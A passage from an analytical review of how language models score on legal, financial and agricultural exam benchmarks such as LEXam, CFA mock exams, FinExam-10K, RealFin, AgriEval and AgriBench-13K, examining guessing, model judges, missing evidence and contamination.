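A simpler explanation is that the models know part of the answer. Five true-or-false statements have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, and the version with 32 options lists all of them, so a candidate has to judge all five statements correctly. If a candidate judges each statement correctly with probability a, independently of the others, the expected accuracy is a⁵. Gemini's accuracy of 0.356 gives a = 0.81.

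With fewer options, a model that misjudges one statement may still find the correct option, because the combination it judged correct is usually not listed. Suppose it then chooses the option that differs from its judgements on the fewest statements, and guesses if options tie. With a = 0.81, its expected accuracy is about 71% for four options, 56% for eight and 44% for 16. Gemini scored 69%, 52% and 45%. The same legal knowledge can thus produce a score of 69% or 36%, even without misleading clues.

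The calculation fits DeepSeek-V3 less well. Its result with 32 options implies about 52% with four, but it scored 59%. Clues in the options or the difficulty of handling a list of 32 combinations could account for some of the difference. Even after correction for blind guessing, Gemini's score falls from 0.58 to 0.34 as the number of options increases.

### Marking the open questions

One open question concerns a contract between A and B, who live in Switzerland, and C, who lives in France. The contract sends disputes either to arbitration in Switzerland or to the French courts. B wants to start arbitration against A, and the task is to decide whether the Swiss Private International Law Act determines the validity of the arbitration clause. According to the professor's answer, the relevant chapter applies only if the arbitration has its seat in Switzerland and at least one party lives abroad.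 Switzerland's highest court counted only the parties to the proceedings, so the Act does not apply, because A and B both live in Switzerland. The professor notes that this view is disputed.

A model cited the wrong article of the Act, did not discuss where the parties live and concluded that the Act applies. A language model acting as judge gave the answer 0.2 out of 1. But under a change to Swiss law in force since January 2021, whether the Act applies depends on where the parties to the arbitration agreement lived when they made it, so C's home in France now counts. The model's conclusion may therefore be right today, although its reasoning is still wrong. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the answers may be out of date, and they recorded the year of each examination so that others can find the outdated ones.

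Three models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, compare each written answer with the professor's, and the lowest of their three scores is used. This limits the effect of a judge that favours its own answers. Qwen3-32B gave its own answers 56.7, while the other two judges gave them about 45. The choice of judge can change the ranking. GPT-5 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 70.2 to 67.4 under the lowest-score rule, but GPT-4o's scores alone would have put Gemini ahead by 82.2 to 78.1.

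To validate the model judges, three Swiss lawyers with doctoral-level training, all co-authors, independently marked 50 answers on a scale from 0 to 10. Their marks had an average correlation of 0.70 and differed by about two points. Fan and colleagues then left out one lawyer at a time and checked whether that lawyer's mark or the model judges' mark was closer to the average of the other two lawyers' marks. The model judges' mark was closer for 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers.

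The model judges can therefore stand in for one of these lawyers about as well as another lawyer could. This is a modest standard, given how much the lawyers disagreed. Giving every answer 3 out of 10 would have been closer in about half of the comparisons, while the model judges were closer in 71%. Fan and colleagues also chose from 12 judges and combinations of judges by comparing them on the same 50 answers, so the result is somewhat too favourable and a fresh set of answers would be a better test.

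The validation applies only to answers written by models. When Fan and colleagues tried the judges on answers written by people, the judges' marks agreed less well with experts' marks. Law students write concisely under time pressure, and the judges' instructions were not designed for such answers. Fan and colleagues therefore did not compare people with models on the open questions.

Fan and colleagues gave 30 four-option questions about Swiss law to a bachelor's student, who got 18 right (60%), and a lawyer with doctoral-level training, who got 24 right (80%). They suggest that advanced legal expertise still beats current reasoning models on these questions, but the evidence is very thin. With 30 questions, the standard error is about 9 percentage points for the student and 7 for the lawyer, and another student or lawyer might have done much better or worse. GPT-5's 62.7% comes from the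 whole four-option test, so it is not directly comparable with either result.

### How far legal knowledge depends on jurisdiction

The answer to the tractor question depends on the country. Under the traditional common law rule, which also decided the dispute over the field, the farmer can withdraw his offer, so only statement ii is correct and the answer changes from B to C. Indian contract law also gives C, while Chinese law, like Swiss law, holds the farmer to his deadline. Even with flawless reasoning, a model that always applied the common law rule would do well on this point in an American or Indian examination and badly in a Swiss or Chinese one.

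In LEXam, models do better on international law and on general subjects such as legal history than on Swiss law. They may know less about Swiss law, but the language of the questions could also explain the gap. Only nine of the 1,596 open test questions on Swiss law are in English, compared with 369 of the 510 on international law.

On the 385 Swiss law questions with four options, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.2% in English and 64.9% in German. The English questions are probably the 137 from an introductory course on Swiss law, since the number matches. They may be easier because the course is introductory, so the difference in scores may not be due to language.

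Another approach is to compare the same models on tests from different countries, including the law part of BhashaBench. The table gives scores from Vals AI, Devane and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues. It includes both scores where Vals AI lists two versions of a model.

| Model | LegalBench (mostly US) | BhashaBench law (India) | LEXam open questions (mostly Swiss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.1 and 82.2 | 76.5 | 56.9 |
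| Qwen3-235B | 80.2 | 76.7 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.7 and 80.8 | 61.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.9 | 68.4 | 51.7 |

GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B are almost equal on the American and Indian tests, but Qwen3-235B is nearly 10 points behind on the Zurich examinations. DeepSeek-V3 is close to both on LegalBench but 15 points behind them on Indian law. A law firm in Mumbai or Zurich could easily choose the wrong model by relying on LegalBench.

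These differences do not isolate the effect of jurisdiction, because the tests also differ in language, format and scoring, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are among the judges for LEXam. A cleaner experiment would give models the same facts several times and change only the country whose law applies, as with the tractor. Giving the common law answer every time would show that a model was ignoring the jurisdiction, while changing the answer but getting the foreign rule wrong would show that it did not know the rule.

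## Financial knowledge: the CFA and FRM examinations

The CFA and FRM curricula are each the same worldwide, so tests based on these examinations avoid most of the problems that differences in national law cause for legal tests. Each stage of the examinations also has its own format, which helps to show which kinds of question models answer poorly.

### What each stage demands

Level I of the CFA examination has 180 standalone multiple-choice questions with three options each. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that questions in official mock examinations average only 146 characters. Many of them test a single concept or formula, such as yield to maturity.

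Level II has 88 questions in sets of four. The four questions in each set share a case of several paragraphs, usually with tables, and the average length rises to 2,148 characters. To value a company, for example, a candidate may have to find its tax rate in one table and its debt in another, and ignore the rest.

Level III centres on portfolio management and wealth planning, and combines multiple-choice questions with written answers. One written question in a mock examination asks whether higher inflation has a positive, neutral or negative effect on shares, and why. The correct choice earns one point, and the justification earns three.

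The FRM examination has two parts with four options per question, so blind guessing earns less there than on the CFA's three-option questions.

### From GPT-4 to models that reason

In 2023 Callanan and colleagues gave GPT-4 mock examinations for CFA Levels I and II. It scored 73.2% at Level I but 57.4% at Level II, where the estimated pass mark was 60% overall and 50% in each topic. The claim that GPT-4 failed Level II is based on this score, which comes from direct answers. With zero-shot chain of thought, GPT-4 scored 61.4%, just above the overall mark.

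Patel, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in December 2025 with newer mock examinations (*Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*). They used 980 questions, with 540 from Level I, 176 from Level II and 264 from Level III. Six reasoning models passed all three levels, judged by estimated pass marks. The table gives scores in per cent for two zero-shot prompts, with direct answers before the slash and chain of thought after it.

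| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.3 / 80.9 | 55.7 / 69.9 | 59.8 / 65.9 | 57.8 / 58.1 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 / 90.6 | 71.6 / 73.9 | 63.6 / 68.9 | 62.8 / 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 90.9 / 91.3 | 85.2 / 85.8 | 81.1 / 81.8 | 70.8 / 72.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.6 / 94.8 | 89.8 / 89.8 | 75.0 / 74.2 | 73.4 / 79.0 |
| Grok 4 | 94.8 / 95.9 | 85.2 / 86.4 | 78.0 / 78.0 | 71.2 / 80.2 |
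| GPT-5 | 96.1 / 96.7 | 94.3 / 92.6 | 73.5 / 75.0 | 71.8 / 71.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.7 / 96.1 | 92.6 / 92.6 | 84.1 / 86.4 | 78.2 / 82.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.6 / 97.0 | 93.2 / 92.0 | 81.8 / 80.3 | 86.6 / 92.0 |

Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its Level II score by 14 points. The same instruction changed the six newer models' scores at Levels I and II by at most 1.7 points, or three of the 176 questions at Level II. As with the LSAT questions, the wording of the prompt made little difference for models that reason before they reply.

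GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also passed all three levels in this experiment. In a 2024 study by Mahfouz and colleagues, it scored 46.2% on the written questions with chain of thought, 20 points lower than here. Patel and colleagues attribute the difference to newer mock examinations and a different version of the model. Such a large gap is a good reason not to measure progress by comparing published scores from different studies. Patel and colleagues made a much better comparison by testing the old and new models on the same questions. The best direct score at Level II was 39 points above GPT-4's.

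Most of the newer models did clearly worse on the multiple-choice questions at Level III than at Level II. Some of the drop may be due to a change in source, since the questions for Levels I and II came from CFA Institute and those for Level III came from AnalystPrep, a company that sells preparation materials. But Yao and colleagues used official questions at all three levels, and OpenAI's o1 still fell from 89.3% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o rose from 59.6% to 64.1%.

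Patel and colleagues also could not rule out contamination. The mock examinations were behind a paywall, but paraphrased versions may have circulated online.

### Errors in calculation

Yao and colleagues gave three OpenAI models 1,560 official mock questions. They then had a GPT model sort the questions into 374 that require a calculation and 1,186 that do not. The table shows the models' zero-shot accuracy on each group.

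| Model | Calculation | Conceptual |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 79.5% |
| o3-mini | 88.5% | 81.3% |
| o1 | 92.5% | 90.6% |

After correction for guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.17 on calculation and 0.69 on concepts. The prompt required the answer letter before a brief explanation, so GPT-4o had to answer before writing out any working, as on BhashaBench. Both reasoning models did better on calculation than on concepts.

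GPT-4o's explanations support the same conclusion. In a second run, the models also received passages from the CFA curriculum, and GPT-4o made 185 errors at Level I. In 55 of these, its reasoning was entirely correct but it chose the wrong letter. The model o1 made only three errors of this kind.

### Errors in ethics

The CFA curriculum includes a code of ethics and professional standards, and language models now make more mistakes on questions about it than on arithmetic. With chain of thought, none of the six newer models that Patel and colleagues tested made a mistake on the 24 Level II questions about economics and quantitative methods. On the 24 ethics questions, GPT-5 got four wrong (17%), while Claude Opus 4.1 and the two Gemini models got five wrong (21%). DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4 got 11 wrong (46%). Ethics made up 15% of the questions at Levels I and II together but 37% of the six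 models' errors.

Five errors in 24 questions give an imprecise error rate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 40%. The questions also share cases, so they are not fully independent. The larger test by Yao and colleagues supports the finding for smaller models. On 60 Level II ethics questions, o3-mini scored 58% and GPT-4o 70%, although o3-mini scored 20 points higher than GPT-4o on Level II as a whole.

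One of GPT-5's errors shows that such questions can depend heavily on judgement. An analyst and his supervisor develop a portfolio model for their own use. Their employer's research director reviews it and says it does not meet the firm's needs. They then sell it to a pension manager and tell their employer. GPT-5 answered that both had broken the standards, because they accepted outside payment before obtaining written consent. According to the answer key, neither had broken them, because they had offered the model to the firm first and disclosed the sale.

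GPT-5 named the relevant rule, but that rule applies only if the payment could conflict with the employer's interests. The dispute is whether a conflict remained after the firm had rejected the model. GPT-5 was too strict, which in a compliance department would waste some time and lose some goodwill. Overlooking a real violation could do far more harm, but both mistakes lower an accuracy score equally.

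Supplying the rules does not seem to help the models with ethics questions. When Yao and colleagues added curriculum passages to the prompts, o1's overall score at Level III rose by almost nine points. But on the Level II ethics questions, GPT-4o and o3-mini scored the same as before, and o1 fell from 88% to 85%. The search may have retrieved the wrong passages, or the models may know the standards but misjudge how they apply.

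Some of the models' errors may come from faulty questions. One Level I question asks which statement is most accurate according to Modigliani and Miller's first proposition, which holds that a company's value does not depend on how much of its funding is debt. The answer marked correct is that shareholders demand a higher return as debt increases, which textbooks usually present as the second proposition. GPT-5 chose the statement that the rising cost of equity exactly offsets the use of cheaper debt, which was marked wrong even though it follows directly from the first proposition.

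### Marking the written answers

Patel and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, mark the written answers against AnalystPrep's reference answers and rubrics. On the inflation question, the expected answer was "neutral", because some companies can pass higher costs on to customers. GPT-5 answered "negative", citing higher interest rates and squeezed margins, but added that companies with exceptional pricing power might escape. o4-mini gave it zero points out of four. A human examiner might have given some credit for the remark about pricing power, which is close to the expected justification.

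A model that marks strictly by a rubric also inherits any weakness in the rubric. One question asks for a fund manager's share of the profits, known as carried interest. Investors put in $200 million and the fund returns $500 million over ten years. The manager charges a fee of 2% a year and receives 20% of the profit above a simple return of 8% a year. The model answer is

20% × ($240 million − $160 million) = $16 million.

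The $160 million is 8% of $200 million for ten years. The solution, as Patel and colleagues reproduce it, does not explain where the $240 million comes from. Subtracting the capital and $40 million in fees from $500 million leaves $260 million, which would give a carried interest of $20 million. GPT-5 started from $260 million but stopped counting the 8% return on capital once investors had received that capital back, as real funds often do, and arrived at $32 million. Its answer earned one point out of three.

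Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, compared a model's marking with a person's. GPT-4.1 and a certified human grader each marked 989 answers from 23 models to 43 written Level III questions. On average, the human awarded 68.4% of the points and GPT-4.1 awarded 62.8%. The two graders gave exactly the same mark to about 70% of the answers.

GPT-4.1 may have marked more harshly than the human partly because its prompt demanded strict marking and ruled out subjective partial credit. It did not appear to favour its own answers, which it scored at 54.4%, 14 points lower than the human did and the largest gap for any model. The gap varied between models, so adding 5.6 points to each score would not correct it. GPT-4.1 gave o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 higher scores than the human did. It ranked o4-mini first and Gemini 2.5 Pro fourth,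 whereas the human ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first and o4-mini third.

The study had only one human grader, so it cannot show whether two people would have agreed any better. It also does not validate o4-mini, the grader that Patel and colleagues used. They warn that model graders tend to give long answers higher marks, which could explain part of the improvement with chain of thought, such as Grok 4's rise from 71.2% to 80.2%. The written scores at Level III are therefore much less certain than the multiple-choice scores.

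### FinExam-10K

Most of these studies contain only a few dozen questions on some topics, and none covers the FRM. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,198 multiple-choice questions from preparation materials for *FINEXAM-10K*, 7,631 for the CFA and 2,567 for the FRM. They published 5,110 and withheld 5,088 for a leaderboard that they plan to update quarterly. Developers can't get the withheld questions from the published benchmark, but models may already have been trained on them through the preparation materials.

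Four people with training in finance checked the questions, options, answer keys and explanations. A reviewer assigned to each exam stage checked its items first, and the lead curator then checked all 10,198. They accepted 95.4% of the items without substantive change and corrected 36 answer keys. The reviewer for CFA Levels II and III had passed Level II, and the FRM reviewer had passed Part I. Nobody on the team had passed CFA Level III or FRM Part II, so the check was weakest for the answer keys at those stages.

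Lin and colleagues tested 17 models zero-shot. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 85.29%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.75%. The best model trained specifically for finance, ODA-Fin-RL-8B, scored 68.07%. Reasoning settings differed between models. GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning off and scored 73.85%, less than the older DeepSeek-R1, so its score is a poor measure of its full ability.

Many questions in the dataset were incomplete. Some had lost their shared case description when Lin and colleagues split sets of questions into separate items, and others had lost a table or chart. The reviewers restored what they could, but 2,573 items still lack information a candidate would need. The table shows Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores in per cent with and without these items.

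| Stage | All items | Items with complete evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CFA Level I | 90.95 | 98.11 |
| CFA Level II | 71.74 | 93.94 |
| CFA Level III | 77.79 | 90.53 |
| FRM Part I | 90.86 | 95.48 |
| FRM Part II | 83.93 | 91.02 |
| Total | 85.29 | 95.96 |

On the full set, all 17 models did worse at Level II than at Level III, and Lin and colleagues conclude that a later stage is not necessarily harder. The missing evidence explains most of this result. On the 7,625 complete items, 14 of the 17 models, including all the leading ones, did better at Level II.

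### Right answers without the evidence

The two totals also imply that Gemini answered 53.7% of the 2,573 incomplete items correctly. It answered 85.29% of all 10,198 items correctly (8,698) and 95.96% of the 7,625 complete ones (7,317), which leaves 1,381 correct answers among the incomplete items.

Of those items, 2,168 are CFA questions with three options and 405 are FRM questions with four. Someone who guessed blindly would expect to get

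(2,168/3 + 405/4) / 2,573 = 32.0%

of them right. The next table repeats the calculation for other models.

| Model | Complete items | Incomplete items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 53.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 93.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning off | 86.0% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.3% | 42.2% |
| Fin-R1-7B | 59.0% | 29.5% |

Gemini got several hundred more of these items right than guessing would explain. This may be because the remaining text contains enough cues to the answer, such as an implausible number among the options or the way the options are worded.

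Some of the questions may also have been in Gemini's training data. Preparation materials normally print the case, questions and answers together, so a model trained on them might reproduce an answer even when the case is missing. Researchers could test this by writing new sets of cases and questions, then giving the same models the old and new questions without the cases. If accuracy fell towards chance only on the new questions, memorization would be the likely explanation.

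Finally, some incomplete items may still be answerable. For example, a question can refer to a missing table but ask only whether an analyst is right that bond prices rise when yields rise, which can be answered without the table. If Gemini answered such items as accurately as the complete ones and guessed on all the others, about 870 of the 2,573 would have to be answerable to produce its score.

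It is hard to say whether as many as 870 of the 2,573 items are answerable. Lin and colleagues identified most of the incomplete items with an automatic labeller and checked its labels by hand on 90 items. The labeller flagged 25 of the 90 as incomplete, and only two of those were complete. At that rate, about 200 of the 2,573 would be answerable.

But the manual check suggests that more items are answerable. It found 1 of 30 easy items, 5 of 30 medium items and 17 of 30 hard items incomplete. Scaled up to the whole benchmark, this gives about 1,400 incomplete items, not 2,573. The estimate is rough because the samples are small. Answerable items could still account for most of Gemini's success, and only a larger manual check could settle whether they do.

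The score on all 10,198 items is hard to interpret. It understates how well Gemini answers questions that contain the necessary evidence, and it gives credit for answers that the evidence cannot support. A model that said the table was missing would get no credit. Lin and colleagues recommend using the complete items for claims about reasoning, but their leaderboard uses the full set.

### The 188 questions that every model missed

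All 17 models answered the same 188 questions incorrectly. Of these questions, 141 lack evidence needed to answer them, and the other 47 are complete. On 41 of the 188, every model chose the same wrong option. If each model had picked independently and at random between two wrong options, the chance of all 17 agreeing on a given question would be about 1 in 65,000.

Distractors based on common mistakes, like those in the bond item, produce some agreement on wrong answers. The models also learned from much of the same text and may share misconceptions. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern among the hard items with complete evidence, where typically 92% of the wrong answers to an item fell on one distractor. Random choice among the distractors would give about 60%.

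A wrong answer key would produce the same result. The position of the correct option may also matter, since A is correct in 44.7% of the 188 questions, compared with 29.9% of the whole benchmark, while the models chose B most often. The 47 complete questions are few enough for a small group of CFA charterholders and certified risk managers to answer without seeing the key.

The hard items with complete evidence also show that calculation is no longer the main obstacle. Only 6% of them are calculations with numerical options, compared with 20% of the whole benchmark, while 53% require judgement or fine distinctions, compared with 44%. CFA Level III and FRM Part II each make up almost twice as large a share of these hard items as of the whole benchmark.

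### Questions with a missing premise

Unlike FinExam-10K, which lost its evidence by accident, *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removes information on purpose. It takes questions in the style of the CFA and Chinese accountancy examinations and deletes a premise that the answer depends on, such as the accounting standard or the valuation method. The questions still read naturally but no longer have a single justified answer.

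The bond item from the beginning would become such a question if its maturity date were removed, because the yield is 7.14% with one year left but about 6.1% with two. A model that still chose 7.14% would be answering as if the question specified one year.

Dai and colleagues kept the original answer keys, so this model would be marked correct. Five general-purpose models scored between 86% and 90% on the English questions with a missing premise. These scores measure how often the models' assumptions matched the question writers', not how often their answers were justified.

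In another version, Dai and colleagues replaced the keyed option with "none of the above". The same five models' scores fell to between 56.9% (DeepSeek-V3) and 72.4% (Gemini 2.5 Flash). When they answered incorrectly, the models mostly chose an option that neither the question nor the original key supported. Several open models have identical scores in both versions, to the second decimal place, so it is unclear from their results whether the change affected them.

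A model can choose "none of the above" without identifying the missing premise. In the bond example, it could assume one year, calculate 7.14% and choose "none of the above" because that figure is not among the options. Dai and colleagues therefore also checked the explanations of eight models. Fin-R1-7B chose the right option in 84.5% of the English questions but identified the missing premise in only 42.5%, which was the best result. CFGPT2-7B chose correctly in 75.2% and identified the premise in 8.5%.

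Filling in a missing premise is sometimes reasonable. Accountants normally assume that a company will stay in business unless there are signs that it won't, and an examination candidate has to choose an answer. Dai and colleagues treat as unanswerable, for example, a question about what an auditor should do after discovering fraud that doesn't name the auditing standard. A practitioner who always works under one standard would reasonably apply it. When a client's money is at stake, though, an adviser should at least state the assumption, and should often ask for the missing information.

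Asking for more information every time would not work either. Lin and colleagues had a model judge whether 1,199 of their questions were answerable from the text supplied. It correctly rejected 595 of the 599 unanswerable questions, but also rejected 320 of the 600 answerable ones. An adviser who behaved like this would turn away more than half of the clients who had provided the necessary facts.

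## Agricultural knowledge: examinations, local conditions and advice to farmers

Dai and colleagues made finance questions unanswerable by deleting premises, but farmers' questions often lack necessary information from the start. The right advice can depend on the soil, the climate, the crop variety, the weather so far this season and the rules on which products a farmer may use, and few people mention all of these when they ask.

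### One nitrogen rate as an item and as a farmer's question

This invented item looks like an ordinary examination question.

> How much nitrogen should an irrigated maize crop receive per hectare?
>
> A. 50 kg   B. 100 kg   C. 150 kg   D. 250 kg

In one irrigated region of South Asia, the correct answer is C. *Agri-SCHOLAR* (Charan, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) gives the official schedule there as 50 kg at sowing, 50 kg four weeks after sowing and 50 kg eight weeks after sowing, for a total of 150 kg, and uses it as the baseline for testing automated farm advice. In a district with more fertile soil or a shorter growing season, the official figure may be 100 kg, which would make C wrong. The question writer can solve this by naming the region, but then the question mainly tests whether the candidate remembers that region's schedule.

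Suppose a farmer in the region asks, "My maize is four weeks old. How much urea should I give it?" According to the schedule, the crop should get 50 kg of nitrogen per hectare. Urea is 46% nitrogen, so this takes 50/0.46 = 109 kg of urea per hectare, or 44 kg per acre, which is just under one 45 kg bag.

This answer would get full marks in an exam, but it may be bad advice. The farmer may have missed the dose at sowing, or spread manure that already supplies much of the nitrogen. Heavy rain tomorrow could wash the urea out of the soil. In the 2023 season, the system that Charan and colleagues tested recommended 97 kg of nitrogen at four weeks, almost twice the official dose, because the crop was about to enter its fastest growth. A good adviser would at least ask what the farmer has already applied and what the weather forecast is.

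The correct answer can also depend on local regulations. *GPT-4 as an Agronomist Assistant?* by Silva, Nunes and colleagues (2023) includes a question from Embrapa, Brazil's agricultural research corporation, about safeners, chemicals that protect a crop from herbicides. The question was whether farmers could use them in sorghum, as farmers in some other countries do. GPT-4's answer was yes, with an explanation of the benefits. Embrapa's answer was that Brazil does not allow it, because no safeners are registered for sorghum there.

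GPT-4 made this mistake even though the prompt said that the question was about Brazilian agriculture. Across 18,955 open questions from Embrapa, however, naming the country and the source in the prompt raised GPT-4's score from 72% to 84% and GPT-3.5's from 59% to 78%. A language model marked each answer right or wrong, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a benchmark that doesn't say where the farm is clearly understates what a model can do when told the location.

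Fanuel, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025), in *AgriRegion*, warn that advice can be sound in one region and disastrous in another. Their system searches documents from North Carolina before it answers and favours those written for places near the user. On 160 questions, its answers matched the reference answers more closely than GPT-4 Turbo's did, with word-overlap scores of 0.82 and 0.70. But in all six examples they publish, GPT-4 Turbo's answer agrees in substance with the reference, for instance on treating soybeans when insects have eaten 15–20% of the leaf area. Several of the questions, such as what causes chilling injury in cucumbers, hardly depend on the region. Part of the gain may therefore come from wording closer to the reference.

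### GPT-4 on agronomy quizzes in 2023

Silva and colleagues' study is known mainly for GPT-4's score of 93% on questions for American crop advisers. The questions came from online quizzes that Certified Crop Advisers take to renew their certification. Silva and colleagues did not use either of the two examinations required for initial certification, one on general agronomy and one that a local board sets on regional conditions and regulations.

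The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in per cent on 312 of the American questions and on 1,723 multiple-choice questions from entrance examinations for Indian agricultural universities.

| Prompt | US quizzes | Indian examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 79 | 65 |
| With a description of the test | 82 | 66 |
| With the description and retrieved text | 93 | 79 |

The zero-shot scores are in the first two rows. For the 93% score, a program searched the study material that advisers read for these quizzes and added relevant passages to the prompt, so GPT-4 took an open-book test. The Indian material was more general, which may explain why the final score was lower there.

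### AgriEval: examination questions from Chinese universities

*AgriEval* (2025) is a much larger test, with 14,697 choice questions and 2,167 open questions in Chinese. Its developers work at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company MemTensor. Two agricultural experts collected more than 500 documents with questions for undergraduates and postgraduates, and kept 400. The documents were mock examinations, official material for postgraduate admission, and past papers that students had shared. All were publicly available, so the questions may be in the training data of the models tested.

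Crop production and protection make up 76% of the questions. The rest cover animal science, fish farming, forestry, grassland and Chinese medicinal herbs. GPT-4 wrote extra distractors, which experts checked, to give each single-answer question seven options, so random guessing is right about 14% of the time. Other questions are true-or-false or have several correct options. When several options are correct, the model must select exactly those options for its answer to count as right.

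The developers sort the questions into four cognitive levels. Memorization questions (49% of the choice questions) ask for facts, terms and standard procedures. Understanding questions (38%) ask, for example, whether a statement is true or which organism fits a description. Inference questions (13%) require, for example, calculating a seeding rate or diagnosing a disease from its symptoms. The open questions form the fourth level, generation.

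Even a question about a particular place may require no local knowledge. One open question asks what pumping capacity a low-lying area in southern Jiangsu needs after a storm. It provides the figures that an engineer there would first have to find: the size of the area, the share of paddy fields, the rainfall, how much water the paddies can hold and how much runs off dry land. The candidate only has to calculate that the pumps must remove 577,600 cubic metres in 44 hours, or 3.65 cubic metres per second.

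The 51 models averaged 41.27% on the choice questions in the zero-shot test, and the best reached 63.21%. The table gives some of the highest scores, with GPT-4o for comparison. Each level's score is an average over its task types, weighted by the number of questions.

| Model | Memorization | Understanding | Inference | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 63.2 | 65.0 | 58.1 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.1 | 65.6 | 56.3 | 62.7 |
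| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.5 | 56.3 | 64.3 | 57.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.8 | 56.2 | 62.7 | 55.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.2 | 55.7 | 58.4 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4o | 47.3 | 52.7 | 51.9 | 50.0 |

Four of the six models scored 5 to 10 points higher on inference than on memorization. Only the two Qwen models scored lower, so the developers' conclusion that models are significantly worse at inference is true only of those two. Qwen-Plus ranked first because of its memorization score, which was almost seven points above DeepSeek-V3's, while its inference score was six points below. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, may have trained them on more Chinese agricultural text or on some of the examination papers.

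Qwen-Plus scored 67% on questions that ask whether a statement is correct and 54% on numerical questions. Even Llama 2 70B, one of the weakest models, got 52% of the statement questions right, which suggests that most of them are true-or-false. If all of them are, and all the numerical questions have seven options, Qwen-Plus did better on the numerical questions after correction for guessing (0.46 versus 0.34).

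### Solved examples, reasoning and shuffled options

The zero-shot prompt told models to give only the answer. *AgriEval* also gives detailed results for five models prompted with five solved examples and with zero-shot chain of thought. The last two columns of the table cover only the 707 numerical questions.

| Model | Zero-shot | Five examples | Chain of thought | Numerical, zero-shot | Numerical, chain of thought |
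|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.5 | 52.1 | 48.4 | 49.2 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.2 | 49.6 | 43.3 | 29.1 | 41.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 43.7 | 40.1 | 43.8 | 22.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.7 | 40.7 | 38.9 | 37.6 | 49.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.4 | 36.5 | 36.8 | 19.3 | 49.7 |

Solved examples raised four of the five scores by one to three points and lowered the fifth by almost four. Chain of thought made a large difference to numerical questions, but these are only 5% of the choice questions, so it barely changed the overall scores. A farm adviser who wanted a model to calculate fertiliser doses could easily reject GLM-4-9B because of its score of 22.7%, although it answers more than half of the numerical questions correctly when it can write out its working.

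Chain-of-thought prompting lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in diagnosing plant diseases from 57% to 31%. Reasoning can lead a model to wrong answers, but parsing errors in the longer replies could also explain such a large drop.

Shuffling the options lowered accuracy by 6.95% on average. If this means percentage points, the average score fell from 41% to about 34%. The developers attribute the drop to the models' preference for early options. When they put 58.5% of the correct answers in late positions, such as D to G, models chose those positions only 37.8% of the time.

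A preference for early options raises a score only if correct answers tend to come early. The developers used GPT-4's distractors to extend the questions from four options to seven. If they added these after the original options, the correct answer was always among the first four, and a model that never chose E, F or G had an advantage. The scores with shuffled options are therefore better estimates of the models' knowledge.

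Three agricultural experts with doctorates answered a sample of 1,500 questions and averaged 70.62%, 4.84 points above the best model. They did worse outside their own specialities. A specialist in wheat diseases, for example, may know little about fish parasites and would not be asked for advice on them. An expert's accuracy within one speciality would be a better standard for judging whether a model can give advice in it.

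### Scores of newer models

More recent models score higher on *AgriEval*. In *AgriJev*, Li (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B zero-shot with its reasoning mode off. The model scored 58.2%, 10 points more than the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B scored in 2025 and 8 more than GPT-4o. Jev 1.13.0, a hosted model designed to choose among given options, scored 67.6%. The comparison with 2025 is approximate because Li prepared the questions and scored the answers separately from the earlier test.

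Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026, so current models may score higher than 67.6%. Scores in agriculture also depend heavily on the test. Jev also scored 90.5% and 92.4% on Chinese tests of plant protection and veterinary medicine, respectively. GPT-4o scored 50.0% on *AgriEval* and 73.5% on the agricultural part of BhashaBench, although part of that gap comes from the different numbers of answer options.

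### AgriBench-13K: a test written by models

People wrote most of *AgriEval*, with GPT-4 adding extra distractors. AgriBench-13K, described in *AgriGPT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is mostly model-generated. Experts defined 13 types of task, such as recommending a treatment or designing an experiment, and the developers prepared 585 seed prompts. Programs running on DeepSeek-R1 then expanded the seeds into 12,780 questions with reference answers. The developers removed duplicates and had people review the results.

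The benchmark contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. Each seed produced about 22 questions on average, and a model that misunderstands one of them is likely to miss others from the same seed. If m is the number of questions per seed and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two of them, the effective number of independent questions is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With n = 12,780, m = 21.8 and an assumed correlation of 0.2, this is about 2,500. Yang and colleagues could estimate the actual correlation from their results.

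The test also favours Yang and colleagues' own model, AgriGPT, because they used the same programs to produce both the test and the 342,000 questions and answers on which they trained the model. They removed test questions that closely resembled training questions, but this cannot remove DeepSeek-R1's style or mistakes. If DeepSeek-R1 recommends the wrong fungicide in both sets, AgriGPT learns the mistake in training and is marked correct for repeating it in the test.

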